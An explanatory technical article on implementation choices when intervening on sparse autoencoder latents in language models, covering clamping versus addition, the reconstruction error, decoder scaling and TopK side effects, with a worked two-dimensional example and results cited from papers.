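# Implementation choices in interventions on sparse autoencoder latents

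## What is an intervention on a sparse autoencoder latent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE's hidden layer. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a personal pronoun or a bug in a program. Intervening on a latent means changing how strongly its direction is present while the language model runs. The researcher then compares the output with that of an unmodified run.

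Researchers intervene on a latent to find out what it contributes to the model's behaviour, or sometimes just to change that behaviour. A one-sentence description of an intervention leaves out several details that an implementation has to specify, so two programs that both "ablate a latent" may pass different vectors to the rest of the network.

### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so partway through the stack the vector is the sum of the original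 token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

This additive structure makes interventions easy to code. A researcher can add a vector to the residual stream, just as each layer does, and all later layers take the altered sum as input.

Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and the rest of the layer works on each position separately. Attention heads only copy information forwards through the text. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's vector at "bar" is the same in both sentences, because the words that show which kind of bar is meant come later.

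To produce text, the model turns the last position's final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. An edit to the residual stream can affect only the layers above it, at its own position and later ones. An edit on one word of the prompt can change a token that the model produces a hundred steps later, since attention heads can still read from that word's position.

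### Encoder, decoder and error

An SAE takes the activation vector x from one place in the network, here the residual stream at one token and one layer. Its encoder computes one number for each latent:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc is a learned list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The number for latent i is its latent activation, f_i. The decoder then builds an approximation of x, the reconstruction, by adding up one decoder direction d_i per latent, each multiplied by its activation, and a constant bias b:

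x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Training rewards the SAE for bringing x̂ close to x but penalises it for using many latents at once. The function σ also helps keep activations sparse. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. TopK keeps only the K largest values, and JumpReLU zeroes every value below a learned threshold.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of what an SAE is meant to do. On the word "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me", it might split the activation into a direction for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports.

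Real SAEs are much larger than this suggests. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a given token. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents for every layer of five open Gemma 3 models from Google. *Gemma Scope 2* uses "latent" for what an SAE learns and "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself is supposed to represent. Many other papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that the SAE has found the model's own concepts.

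The reconstruction never matches x exactly. The error term e is whatever remains, e = x − x̂, and putting it back gives an identity that holds at every token by definition:

x = b + Σ f_i d_i + e

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) starts from this identity and treats the error as part of the model's computation, alongside the latents. The error can be substantial. In the paper's SAEs for a 70-million-parameter model, it accounts for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explain at least 65% of the variance, so the error could account for up to about a third.

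An activation of 4 in one codebase may not mean the same as an activation of 4 in another, because decoder directions can differ in length. Marks and colleagues give every decoder direction d_i length 1, so f_i alone measures how much latent i adds. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and report f_i multiplied by the length of d_i.

### An example in two dimensions

A toy case with two latents and a two-entry residual stream is enough to follow all the algebra in later sections. Take:

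- decoder directions d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1
- latent activations f_1 = 2 and f_2 = 4
- no bias
- the model's actual activation x = (5, 3.5)

The reconstruction and the error follow:

x̂ = 2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 3.2)

e = (5, 3.5) − (4.4, 3.2) = (0.6, 0.3)

The component of x along d_1 is 5, although latent 1's activation is only 2. Latent 2 contributes another 2.4 because its direction overlaps with d_1, and the error contributes the remaining 0.6. A latent's activation is therefore the value the encoder computes, which can differ from the component of x along the latent's direction.

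Both latents in the example are a little too weak, since activations of 2.375 and 4.375 would have rebuilt x perfectly. Templeton and colleagues describe this fault in SAEs whose training penalises the total size of the activations, because the penalty systematically shrinks them. A real SAE of a large model also misses many of the model's concepts altogether, and whatever it fails to capture ends up in the error e.

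### Why researchers change latents

Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common. This shows what the latent responds to, but not whether anything in the model depends on it. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent could in principle respond reliably to something and have no function.

Their work on one latent combines the two kinds of evidence. The latent was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on misspellings in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. These observations support the label "errors in code", but they only concern the latent's inputs. The researchers then forced the latent to a high value while the model processed correct code, and the model produced an error message. When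 they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model produced the output that the correct program would have given.

Observation alone can't always show which latent a model uses. In the toy example, suppose that latent 2 is always exactly twice as active as latent 1 in ordinary text, and that some score of the model's output always equals f_2. The score then also equals 2f_1, so no amount of ordinary text will reveal which latent it depends on. Setting latent 2 to zero while keeping latent 1 at 2 will, because the score drops from 4 to 0 if it depends on latent 2 and stays at 4 if it depends on latent 1.

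Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. We can learn from ordinary text how the output behaves only along the variation in activations that such text produces. If an edit moves the activation outside that variation, then for a broad class of possible models no correlation, difference of means or similar statistic determines even the sign of the edit's effect. A researcher with the model's weights can measure the effect by making the edit, or estimate it from the model's gradients if the edit is small.

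Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* that a latent that is active when a model gets multiple-choice questions wrong may track uncertainty, the answer format or the position of an option without causing any wrong answers. Even an exact match between a latent's decoder direction and a known feature is not enough to show that the latent detects that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the case where the direction matches but the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present.

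A latent can also promote tokens other than those that activate it most strongly. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that mainly detect patterns in the input from latents that mainly promote particular output tokens. One of their examples in a Gemma 2 model promotes "hair" and its variants, but none of its top activating tokens are among the tokens it promotes. Someone labelling the latent from those activating tokens would have had little reason to guess "hair".

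### Steering and ablation

Steering usually means raising a latent's activation, often on text where it would be inactive, to see what the model then does. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced the Gemma 3 SAEs, illustrates this with a model whose default reply is that it has no feelings or personal preferences. With a set of "pirate" latents switched on, the reply is that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure. Ablation removes an active latent to see what the model does without it.

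In the toy example, with the rest of x unchanged, raising latent 1 from 2 to 5 adds 3 × (1, 0) to x and gives (8, 3.5). Setting latent 2 to zero instead subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (2.6, 0.3).

If steering works, the later layers respond to the direction when it is present at that strength, but the model may still not use it in ordinary text. Ablation gives more direct evidence of use, but only for the texts tested. Those texts have to activate the latent, because setting it to zero changes nothing where it is already zero. A sparse latent is zero at most tokens, so ablating it on a random sample of text would mostly change nothing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore test each latent on the prompts where it is most active, up to ten per latent.

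Some papers use these terms more loosely and call any change to a latent "steering", including a push below zero, as in the code-error experiment. The encoders described above never output negative activations, so pushing a latent below zero goes beyond removing it and adds the reverse of its direction to the residual stream.

### The decisions behind an edit

Guo and colleagues write an intervention as x + Δ(x), the activation plus an edit that may depend on the activation. A researcher who wants to change a latent has to make six decisions to specify Δ and how the model is run.

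1. The form of the edit. Clamping sets the latent to a chosen value whatever it was before, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. Addition adds a fixed multiple of d_i whatever the latent's value was; the steering in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a paper on sycophancy in language models, takes this form. Scaling multiplies the current value by a factor, the method in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026). Scaling cannot switch on a latent whose value is zero.

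2. The error term. After changing the latent, the program can add e back to the edited reconstruction, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, or pass on the edited reconstruction alone, as Arad and colleagues do.

3. The value. An ablation can put the latent at zero, at its average over some set of inputs, or at the value it takes on another input. Steering needs a strength and a unit for it, such as a multiple of the latent's highest observed activation.

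4. The token positions. Templeton and colleagues edit every position. Guo and colleagues steer at the final position only, but ablate at every position except the first. Nourbakhsh and colleagues choose a span, for instance the question or the block of answer options.

5. The layers. Each of these SAEs belongs to one place in the network, so choosing a latent also chooses a layer. With a suite such as the one from McDougall and colleagues, which covers every layer, a researcher can also edit several layers in the same run.

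6. What happens downstream. Normally the later layers recompute everything from the edited vector, so attention heads may read from different positions and latents further up may change too. A researcher can instead hold some of those later parts at the values they had in the untouched run.

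## When is clamping a latent the same as adding its decoder direction?

Researchers who steer a model with an SAE latent usually either clamp the latent or add a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, uses addition in its main results and notes that most of Anthropic's work clamps instead. At a token where the latent is inactive, clamping it to 10 and adding 10 times its decoder direction give the same vector. Where the latent is active, the two results differ by the latent's original activation times its decoder direction (f_i d_i). Both statements assume a linear decoder and clamping code that keeps the SAE's error term. They also assume that both programs measure strength in the same units, which is often false in real code.

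### The clamping procedure

Templeton and colleagues clamp a latent in three steps. The program splits the activation x into the reconstruction x̂ and the error e. It then rebuilds the reconstruction with latent i at a chosen value c and every other latent at its own value. Finally it adds e back unchanged and passes the sum to the later layers:

x′ = b + Σ_{j≠i} f_j d_j + c d_i + e

The original activation is x = b + Σ f_j d_j + e. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the bias, the error and all the other latents, which leaves

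x′ = x + (c − f_i) d_i

The cancellation works because the decoder is linear, so latent i contributes f_i d_i regardless of the other latents' values. The SAE's reconstruction error appears in both lines, so it cancels however large it is. A program can therefore skip the reconstruction and compute only f_i.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* gets the same form by decoding the latents before and after the edit and adding the difference between the two decodings to the activation. For a latent scaled by a factor s, that difference is (s − 1) f_i d_i. If a program instead passes on the edited reconstruction without adding e, the formula no longer holds, and in the two-dimensional example the result is off by (0.6, 0.3).

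The common edits all have this form. The last column shows each edit applied to latent 1 in the example, where x = (5, 3.5), f_1 = 2 and d_1 = (1, 0).

| Edit | Vector added to x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping to c = 10 | (c − f_i) d_i | (13, 3.5) |
| Addition with a = 10 | a d_i | (15, 3.5) |
| Scaling by s = 5 | (s − 1) f_i d_i | (13, 3.5) |
| Zero ablation | −f_i d_i | (3, 3.5) |

The edits all move x along the same line and differ only in distance. Zero ablation is clamping with c = 0, or scaling with s = 0. At a token where the latent's activation is 2, clamping it to 10, scaling it by 5 and adding 8 d_1 are the same edit, so no measurement there could distinguish them.

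### Active and inactive tokens

The edits differ when f_i varies across the tokens of a text. The next table gives the multiple of d_i that each edit adds at a token where the latent is inactive, weakly active, or already above the target of 10.

| Edit | f_i = 0 | f_i = 2 | f_i = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, a = 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clamping to 10 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Clamping to 10, upwards only | 10 | 8 | 0 |
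| Clamping to 10, only where active | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| Scaling by 5 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | −12 |

Two of these rows are variants of clamping from the literature. *AxBench* tried a version that changes the latent only if it is below the target. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its software has a "clamp" action that sets the latent to the chosen value only where it is above zero, and a separate "add" action that applies at every position. These two actions differ even at inactive tokens, where Templeton and colleagues' clamping would match addition. The
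description "we clamped the latent to 10" is therefore not enough to tell whether the intervention made a large change at inactive tokens or none.

Ordinary clamping and addition differ only at tokens where the latent is active before the edit. In one family of public SAEs studied in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026), 16 of 32,768 latents are active at each token, so the average latent is active at one token in 2,048. This average probably understates how often the two edits differ in a steering experiment. If steering works, the model starts to write about the latent's concept, and the latent is likely to become active by itself on that text. Clamping then adds less than before, while addition still adds the full amount. *AxBench* reports different steering scores for the two methods.

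Clamping also removes differences between tokens that addition preserves. Adding 10 d_i to the three tokens in the table gives latent values of 10, 12 and 22, whereas clamping sets all three to 10. Later layers can then no longer use this latent to locate the concept in the text, though other latents or the reconstruction error may still carry that information.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for the Qwen language models, describes steering as adding αd to the model's activation, where d is the feature's decoder direction and a negative α suppresses the feature. To remove a latent exactly, α has to equal −f_i, where f_i is the latent's value at that token. A fixed α of −2 therefore matches zero ablation only where f_i is 2. Where f_i is 12, it leaves most of the latent's contribution in place, and where the latent is inactive, it still adds −2d.

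### Removing a latent and removing its direction

Some papers use the word "clamping" for a different operation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines it as h + αv − uuᵀh, where h is the activation, v is a steering vector and u is v rescaled to length 1. The last term subtracts the whole projection of h onto u, regardless of its source, and αv adds the new amount. The paper cites Templeton and colleagues as earlier users of clamping, but the procedure Templeton and colleagues used subtracts only the latent's own contribution.

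In the example, projecting out d_1 gives (0, 3.5), while zero ablation of latent 1 gives (3, 3.5). Latent 2 and the error contribute the remaining 3 along d_1. Adding 10 d_1 after the projection gives (10, 3.5), whereas clamping latent 1 to 10 gives (13, 3.5).

For a decoder direction of length 1, the general relation is

d_i · x = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} f_j (d_j · d_i) + b · d_i + e · d_i

Projection removes all the terms on the right, and zero ablation removes only the first. They give the same result when the other terms add up to zero.

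Two decoder directions usually overlap only slightly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports an average absolute cosine of 0.043 between pairs of decoder directions in a standard SAE for a 70-million-parameter model, compared with about 0.035 for random directions in the same 512-dimensional space. Another latent would typically contribute about 4% of its activation to d_i · x. But 40 latents are active at each token in that SAE, their contributions can add up, and latents with related meanings probably overlap much more than average. The bias and the error also contribute to d_i · x.

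Zero ablation and projection also differ on tokens where the latent is inactive. Suppose latent 1 is inactive and everything else in the example stays the same, so that x = (3, 3.5). Zero ablation changes nothing. Projection still gives (0, 3.5), and any change in the output comes from removing the parts of latent 2 and the error that lie along latent 1's direction. Projection is therefore a reasonable test of whether later layers use anything along a direction, but a poor test of whether they use a particular latent, because the effect may come from something else that overlaps with that latent's direction.

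### The length of the decoder direction

A clamp value c counts multiples of d_i, so the size of the edit depends on the length of d_i. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that multiplying the encoder by a number and dividing the decoder by the same number leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the reconstruction doesn't determine the length of d_i. A latent with f_i = 2 and a direction of length 1 could equally well have f_i = 20 and a direction of length 0.1. Clamping it to 10 strengthens it by 8 units in the residual stream in the first version and weakens it by 1 unit in the second.

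Without a convention for the length of decoder directions, training could reduce a penalty on an SAE's activations by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. One convention rescales every decoder direction to length 1 during training. Jedryszek and Crook list this among the defaults of SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs. Templeton and colleagues instead leave the length free and multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

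When decoder directions aren't constrained to unit length, clamping and addition can disagree even at tokens where the latent is inactive. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) divides each decoder direction by its length before adding it, so a coefficient of 10 moves the activation by 10 units. If d_i has length 0.5, clamping the encoder's raw output f_i to 10 moves the activation by only 5. To make the two match, the researcher has to measure the latent as f_i times the length of d_i.

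Papers also report strength on different scales. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments, a clamp value of 10 means ten times the highest activation that the latent reached on the SAE's training data. *AxBench* also multiplies its steering factor by a maximum activation, for both addition and clamping. *Steering grids* gives its coefficient in units of the residual stream. In the Qwen model it tested, the average activation vector over prompt tokens is 1,577 units long, so a coefficient of 10 would be a change of less than 1%, and the paper uses coefficients such as −1,000.

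Even that unit doesn't keep the relative size of an edit constant. In the same Qwen model, activations at generated tokens have an average length of about 840 units, so an edit of 1,000 units is about 63% of the typical length in the prompt and about 119% in the reply.

### SAEs trained on rescaled activations

Many SAEs work on a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues first multiply all activations by one constant, chosen so that the average squared length equals the number of entries in the vector. If residual stream vectors have 4,096 entries and a typical length of 1,600, rescaling reduces the typical length to 64, the square root of 4,096. The SAE then works with vectors 1/25 as long as the model's.

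The edit (c − f_i) d_i is then in the SAE's units, and the program has to multiply it by 25 before adding it to the raw stream. Code that rescales the activation, edits it and undoes the rescaling does this automatically. Code that loads d_i from the SAE's weights and adds the edit to the stream without rescaling it makes the edit 25 times too weak. Li converts all latent values back to the residual stream's units so that they are comparable between SAEs. Subtracting a fixed mean before encoding requires no correction, because the mean cancels just as the bias does.

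Rescaling each token separately is harder to undo. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 SAEs on diffusion transformers, which are models that generate images. They prepared the inputs in five ways. One of them, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a token's own entries and divides by a scale r computed from that same token. A program that clamps the latent and then reverses this step with the stored mean and scale produces

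x′ = x + r (c − f_i) d_i

Because r varies from token to token, clamping the latent to the same c moves the raw activation by different distances, even at tokens where the latent is inactive. Adding a fixed multiple of d_i therefore does not reproduce the clamp.

Xu and colleagues subtract the average of the direction's entries, rescale the result to length 1 and add it with a strength set relative to the typical length of the raw activations. They don't reverse the normalisation. Their method is a sensible way to compare strengths between SAEs, but it is addition, and its strength doesn't correspond to clamping the latent to any one value.

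### Values read before the nonlinearity

In the formula, f_i is the latent's activation after the nonlinearity. A program can easily use the value before the nonlinearity, which Li calls the encoder score, by mistake. An inactive latent has an activation of zero, but its encoder score can be any value too low to activate the latent.

If the score is −3 and the program subtracts it instead of f_i, clamping to 10 adds 13 d_i rather than the correct 10 d_i. In a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 2, a latent with a score of 1.5 is inactive, and the same mistake adds 8.5 d_i. The mistake affects zero ablation more, because zero ablation should change nothing at tokens where the latent is inactive, but the mistake makes it change nearly all of them.

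The clamping formula in the appendix of *AxBench* computes the latent as the encoder matrix times the activation. It omits the encoder's bias and nonlinearity, although the paper's formula for detecting concepts includes both. The authors may have simplified the notation and used the correct values in their code. Implementing the printed formula literally gives an edit that differs from Templeton and colleagues' clamping at almost every token.

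### Edits made before a top-k selection

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) defines TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent values at each token. If the program edits a latent after this selection, the usual formula holds. If it edits the latent's score before the selection, the edit can change which other latents are kept, so the formula may not hold.

Suppose the SAE in the example keeps two latents, and a third latent has direction (0, 1) and a score of 1.5, just too low to be selected. Setting latent 1 to zero before the selection unintentionally activates latent 3, which takes the free place. The result is (3, 5), whereas setting latent 1 to zero after the selection gives (3, 3.5). Clamping latent 3 to 10 before the selection unintentionally ablates latent 1, the weaker of the two active latents. The result is (3, 13.5), whereas clamping after the selection gives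 (5, 13.5).

The unintended change is usually modest. In the public SAEs that Li measured, the lowest selected score is 6–15% of the highest score at the same token, and the best unselected score is only slightly lower. A strong clamp will have a much larger effect than such a change. But when a weak latent is ablated, its replacement can be nearly as active as the original.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant in which editing one latent doesn't normally displace another, because after training the SAE compares each latent with a fixed threshold. During training, it instead selects the largest values across a whole batch of tokens. If a program leaves the SAE in training mode, an edit at one token can therefore displace a latent at a different token, or even in a different text.

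With ReLU or JumpReLU, a program can compute f_i using only latent i's encoder vector, offset and threshold (if any), but with TopK, as *AxBench* notes, it has to load the entire encoder, because whether latent i is active depends on the scores of all the other latents.

### Encoding the edited activation again

A natural check on clamping code is to run the encoder on the edited activation and see whether latent i now has the value c. Correct code will usually fail this check. Write w_i for latent i's encoder vector, which is row i of W_enc. The edit changes the latent's score by (c − f_i)(w_i · d_i). If the latent was active and stays active, the encoder now returns

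f_i + (c − f_i)(w_i · d_i)

This equals c only if w_i · d_i = 1, or if c was already the latent's value. Training doesn't force that product to be 1, and the two vectors often point in noticeably different directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares them in public SAEs. For Gemma-2-9B, their average cosine similarity is about 0.8 at most layers and about 0.55 at early ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is well below the Gemma values throughout.

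If a latent's encoder and decoder vectors both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, clamping the latent from 2 to 10 and then re-encoding gives 8.4. For an inactive latent with a score of −3, the same clamp gives 5, because the edit adds 8 to the negative score. Encoder vectors can also be longer than 1, and the re-encoded value may then exceed 10.

For the same reason, applying the clamp twice gives a different result from applying it once. If a program accidentally runs the edit a second time, the latent starts at 8.4 and the program adds another 1.6 d_i. A better check is to compare x′ − x with (c − f_i) d_i.

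Clamping changes only latent i in the decoder's input, but running the encoder on the edited activation can give different values for other latents too. The pre-activation of any other latent j shifts by (c − f_i)(w_j · d_i), which can switch that latent on or off.

TopK SAEs are especially sensitive to such shifts. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs from adjacent layers, Li zeroed one latent in the first SAE and checked which latents the second SAE selected. The set of selected latents changed in 74–89% of cases, and weakening the latent by 10% changed it in 19–25%. When zeroing changed the set, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations, because a latent that crosses the cutoff jumps between zero and the cutoff value. The corresponding share was 5% in a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents fade smoothly to zero.

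Li also decoded the entering and leaving latents back into activation space, and the resulting change was larger than the actual change in the model's activation. A long list of latents that switch on or off after an edit can therefore exaggerate the edit's effect.

### What ablation tests

Liu and Deng describe a latent as a pair of vectors: an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder direction that writes to it. Zero ablation subtracts f_i d_i, so it removes what the latent writes. It doesn't test whether the researcher has correctly described the inputs that activate the latent.

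Their own experiment tests only how latents' decoder directions affect the output. They used the weights alone to pick latents whose decoder directions should promote a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust". They then ablated up to 100 of these per layer, each on the prompt that activates it most, and measured the change in the score of the token that the latent should promote most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and the model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents that were active at the same position.

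Liu and Deng matched the pairs on the length of the decoder direction, but the length of the removed vector also depends on the activation f_i, which multiplies that direction. The latents under test were at their peak activation, while their partners only had to be active, so part of the gap may come from removing a larger vector. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given its size.

In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found many latents whose encoder vectors match a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of tokens. They didn't use ablation to confirm what these latents recognise. To test that, a researcher has to change the input text and check whether f_i changes as the label predicts.

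Addition relies on the encoder even less than ablation does, because the added vector a d_i does not depend on it. Two latents with the same decoder direction would therefore give identical steering results for the same a, even if they were active on completely different texts.

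## What changes when the reconstruction error is left out?

Some programs skip the last step of clamping, which adds the error back, and pass the edited reconstruction to the later layers on its own. The result is

x′ = x̂ + (c − f_i) d_i = x + (c − f_i) d_i − e

Latent i changes by the same amount as before, but the program now also subtracts the error. In the two-dimensional example, where e = (0.6, 0.3), the two versions give these vectors:

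| Edit to latent 1 | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3.5) | (4.4, 3.2) |
| Clamped to 10 | (13, 3.5) | (12.4, 3.2) |
| Set to zero | (3, 3.5) | (2.4, 3.2) |

Even when the researcher edits no latents, as in the first row, leaving out the error changes the vector that later layers receive, so the output can change.

The clamp in the second row moves x by 8 units, and the error is only 0.67 units long, so leaving it out makes little difference there. For a small edit, leaving out the error can matter more than the edit. Scaling latent 1 by 0.9, for example, moves x by 0.2 units, less than a third of the error's length. Leaving out the error also affects far more tokens than the edit does, because it changes the activation at every token that the program sends through the SAE, including the many where the latent is inactive.

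One remedy is to compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited reconstruction instead of the untouched model. Delisle and Tan (2026) do this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, using cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token. A higher loss means worse predictions. They run the model on the reconstruction, set a latent to zero, and take the resulting rise in loss as that latent's importance. They separately measure the "splice cost", which is the rise in loss from replacing the original activations with the reconstruction.

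This separates the two changes, but the latent's measured effect can still depend on whether the error is included, because the later layers aren't linear. Suppose a later neuron outputs the amount by which the first entry exceeds 4.5, or zero if it doesn't. With the error kept, ablating latent 1 lowers the first entry from 5 to 3 and the neuron's output from 0.5 to 0. With the error dropped, the first entry falls from 4.4 to 2.4 and the neuron outputs zero both times, so there is no measured effect on this neuron even though the experiment uses the right baseline.

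A paper's wording can leave some doubt about whether the error was kept. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for making models follow instructions, keeps it. The paper's formulas and algorithm add latent directions to the original residual stream activation, with the algorithm using 15 latents by default. Adding 10 d_1 in the example this way gives (15, 3.5). However, the text describes steering as adding a scaled latent direction to the SAE's outputs, which, taken literally, would drop the error and give (14.4, 3.2).

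### How much an SAE misses

The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet may leave up to 35% of the variance in activations to the reconstruction error. Because variance is a squared distance, an error with 35% of the variance is about 59% as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average activation.

A 35% reconstruction error is large compared with one latent's contribution. As a rough guide, suppose that 300 latents are active at a token and share the other 65% equally, at right angles to each other. Removing one of them would then move the activation about a thirteenth as far as dropping the error would. Real latents vary a lot in strength, but an experiment that ablates one latent and also drops an error of this size mostly tests the effect of dropping the error.

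SAEs with much better scores can still miss a lot. Delisle and Tan studied the middle layers of ten models and found that a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in activations. This direction comes from massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the vector at a few tokens. These values can be mostly the same whatever the text. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score almost automatically. If the direction holds 99% of the variance and the SAE misses 30% of the remaining variance, it still explains 99.7% of the total.

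Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B are an extreme case. They explain 99.96% of total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The problem is milder in Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share of variance is about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as overall.

Delisle and Tan's fix is to remove the dominant direction from the activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the direction back to the SAE's output. In the models with the most dominant directions, this reduced the degradation from splicing in the SAE's output by up to 44%.

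### The cost in predictions

Researchers often report the cost of dropping the error as a recovered share of the loss. *SharedSAE* (2026) defines it as

recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstruction) / (L_ablated − L_clean)

L_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, L_reconstruction is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_ablated is the loss when the average activation replaces every activation at that layer. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than the average activation. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses the same formula, but its worst case sets all the activations to zero.

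The score depends on the choice of worst case, and both versions can make a substantial degradation look small. Suppose the loss is 2.0 in the untouched model, 2.4 with the reconstruction, 6 with the average activation and 10 with zeros. The SAE then scores 90% if the worst case is the average activation and 95% if it is zeros, even though the reconstruction has reduced the geometric mean probability of the true next token by a third. The model's behaviour can also change while the loss stays the same, since the model may give the true token the same probability but change the probabilities of other tokens.

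Recent measurements of how much the loss rises when the error is left out vary widely. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, with reconstructions. Each reconstruction was computed from an unmodified activation, so errors could not build up from layer to layer. The loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398, which lowers the average probability of the true token by about 13%. The SAEs in this test explained less variance than ordinary SAEs but gave a lower loss, so explained variance is a poor guide to how much the loss will rise.

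*ScopeSAE* even reports reconstructions that predict text better than the original activations do, with a recovered share of 1.03 at 64 active latents per token. The loss was still 0.206 lower than in the untouched model when the method used the model's own top prediction, instead of the true next token, to choose which layer to reconstruct. Access to the true next token therefore does not fully explain the improvement. Someone who wants to explain the original model should be wary of this improvement too, because the model behaves differently when it runs on reconstructions.

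The drop in performance also depends on the text. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about images. Substituting reconstructions at the image tokens lowered accuracy only slightly, but substituting them at all tokens lowered it to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers. According to the paper, this is likely because the SAEs were trained mainly on image captions with simple instructions, whereas the test used complex multiple-choice questions.

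These figures don't show whether leaving out the error is worse than any other change of the same size. In an early comparison on GPT-2, substituting the reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation equally far in a random direction, which suggested that SAE errors were "pathological". Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result on about 2 million tokens but questioned the baseline, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others and a random direction doesn't reflect this. They argue that it is fairer to move the activation along the difference between two other real activations.

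The SAE error's effect was generally similar to that baseline, and nearly identical at layer 6, though the match varied considerably between layers. So the error is about as disruptive as a realistic change of the same length. I would not call that pathological, but it is too disruptive to treat as harmless noise.

Training can directly reduce how much leaving out the error changes the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs while running the language model on their reconstructions, and penalised differences between its predictions and those of the untouched model. Lee and Heimersheim tested earlier SAEs trained with a similar aim. These SAEs can leave predictions nearly unchanged even though their reconstructions are far from the original activations. But when Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error beyond about 50 units, its effect rose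 sharply (two activations in the layer they tested are typically about 82 units apart). A strong edit on top of such a reconstruction may therefore cause more damage than the small effect of the reconstruction alone suggests.

### Robots running on reconstructions

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* studies models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It first leaves the error out and runs each model on unedited reconstructions to check how much of the behaviour the SAE preserves. It then keeps the error in when testing individual latents.

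The first check gave opposite results for two models, OpenVLA and π0.5. The table shows how often they completed simulated tasks such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere.

| Model and layer | Variance explained | Success, untouched | Success, reconstruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
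| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action part, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

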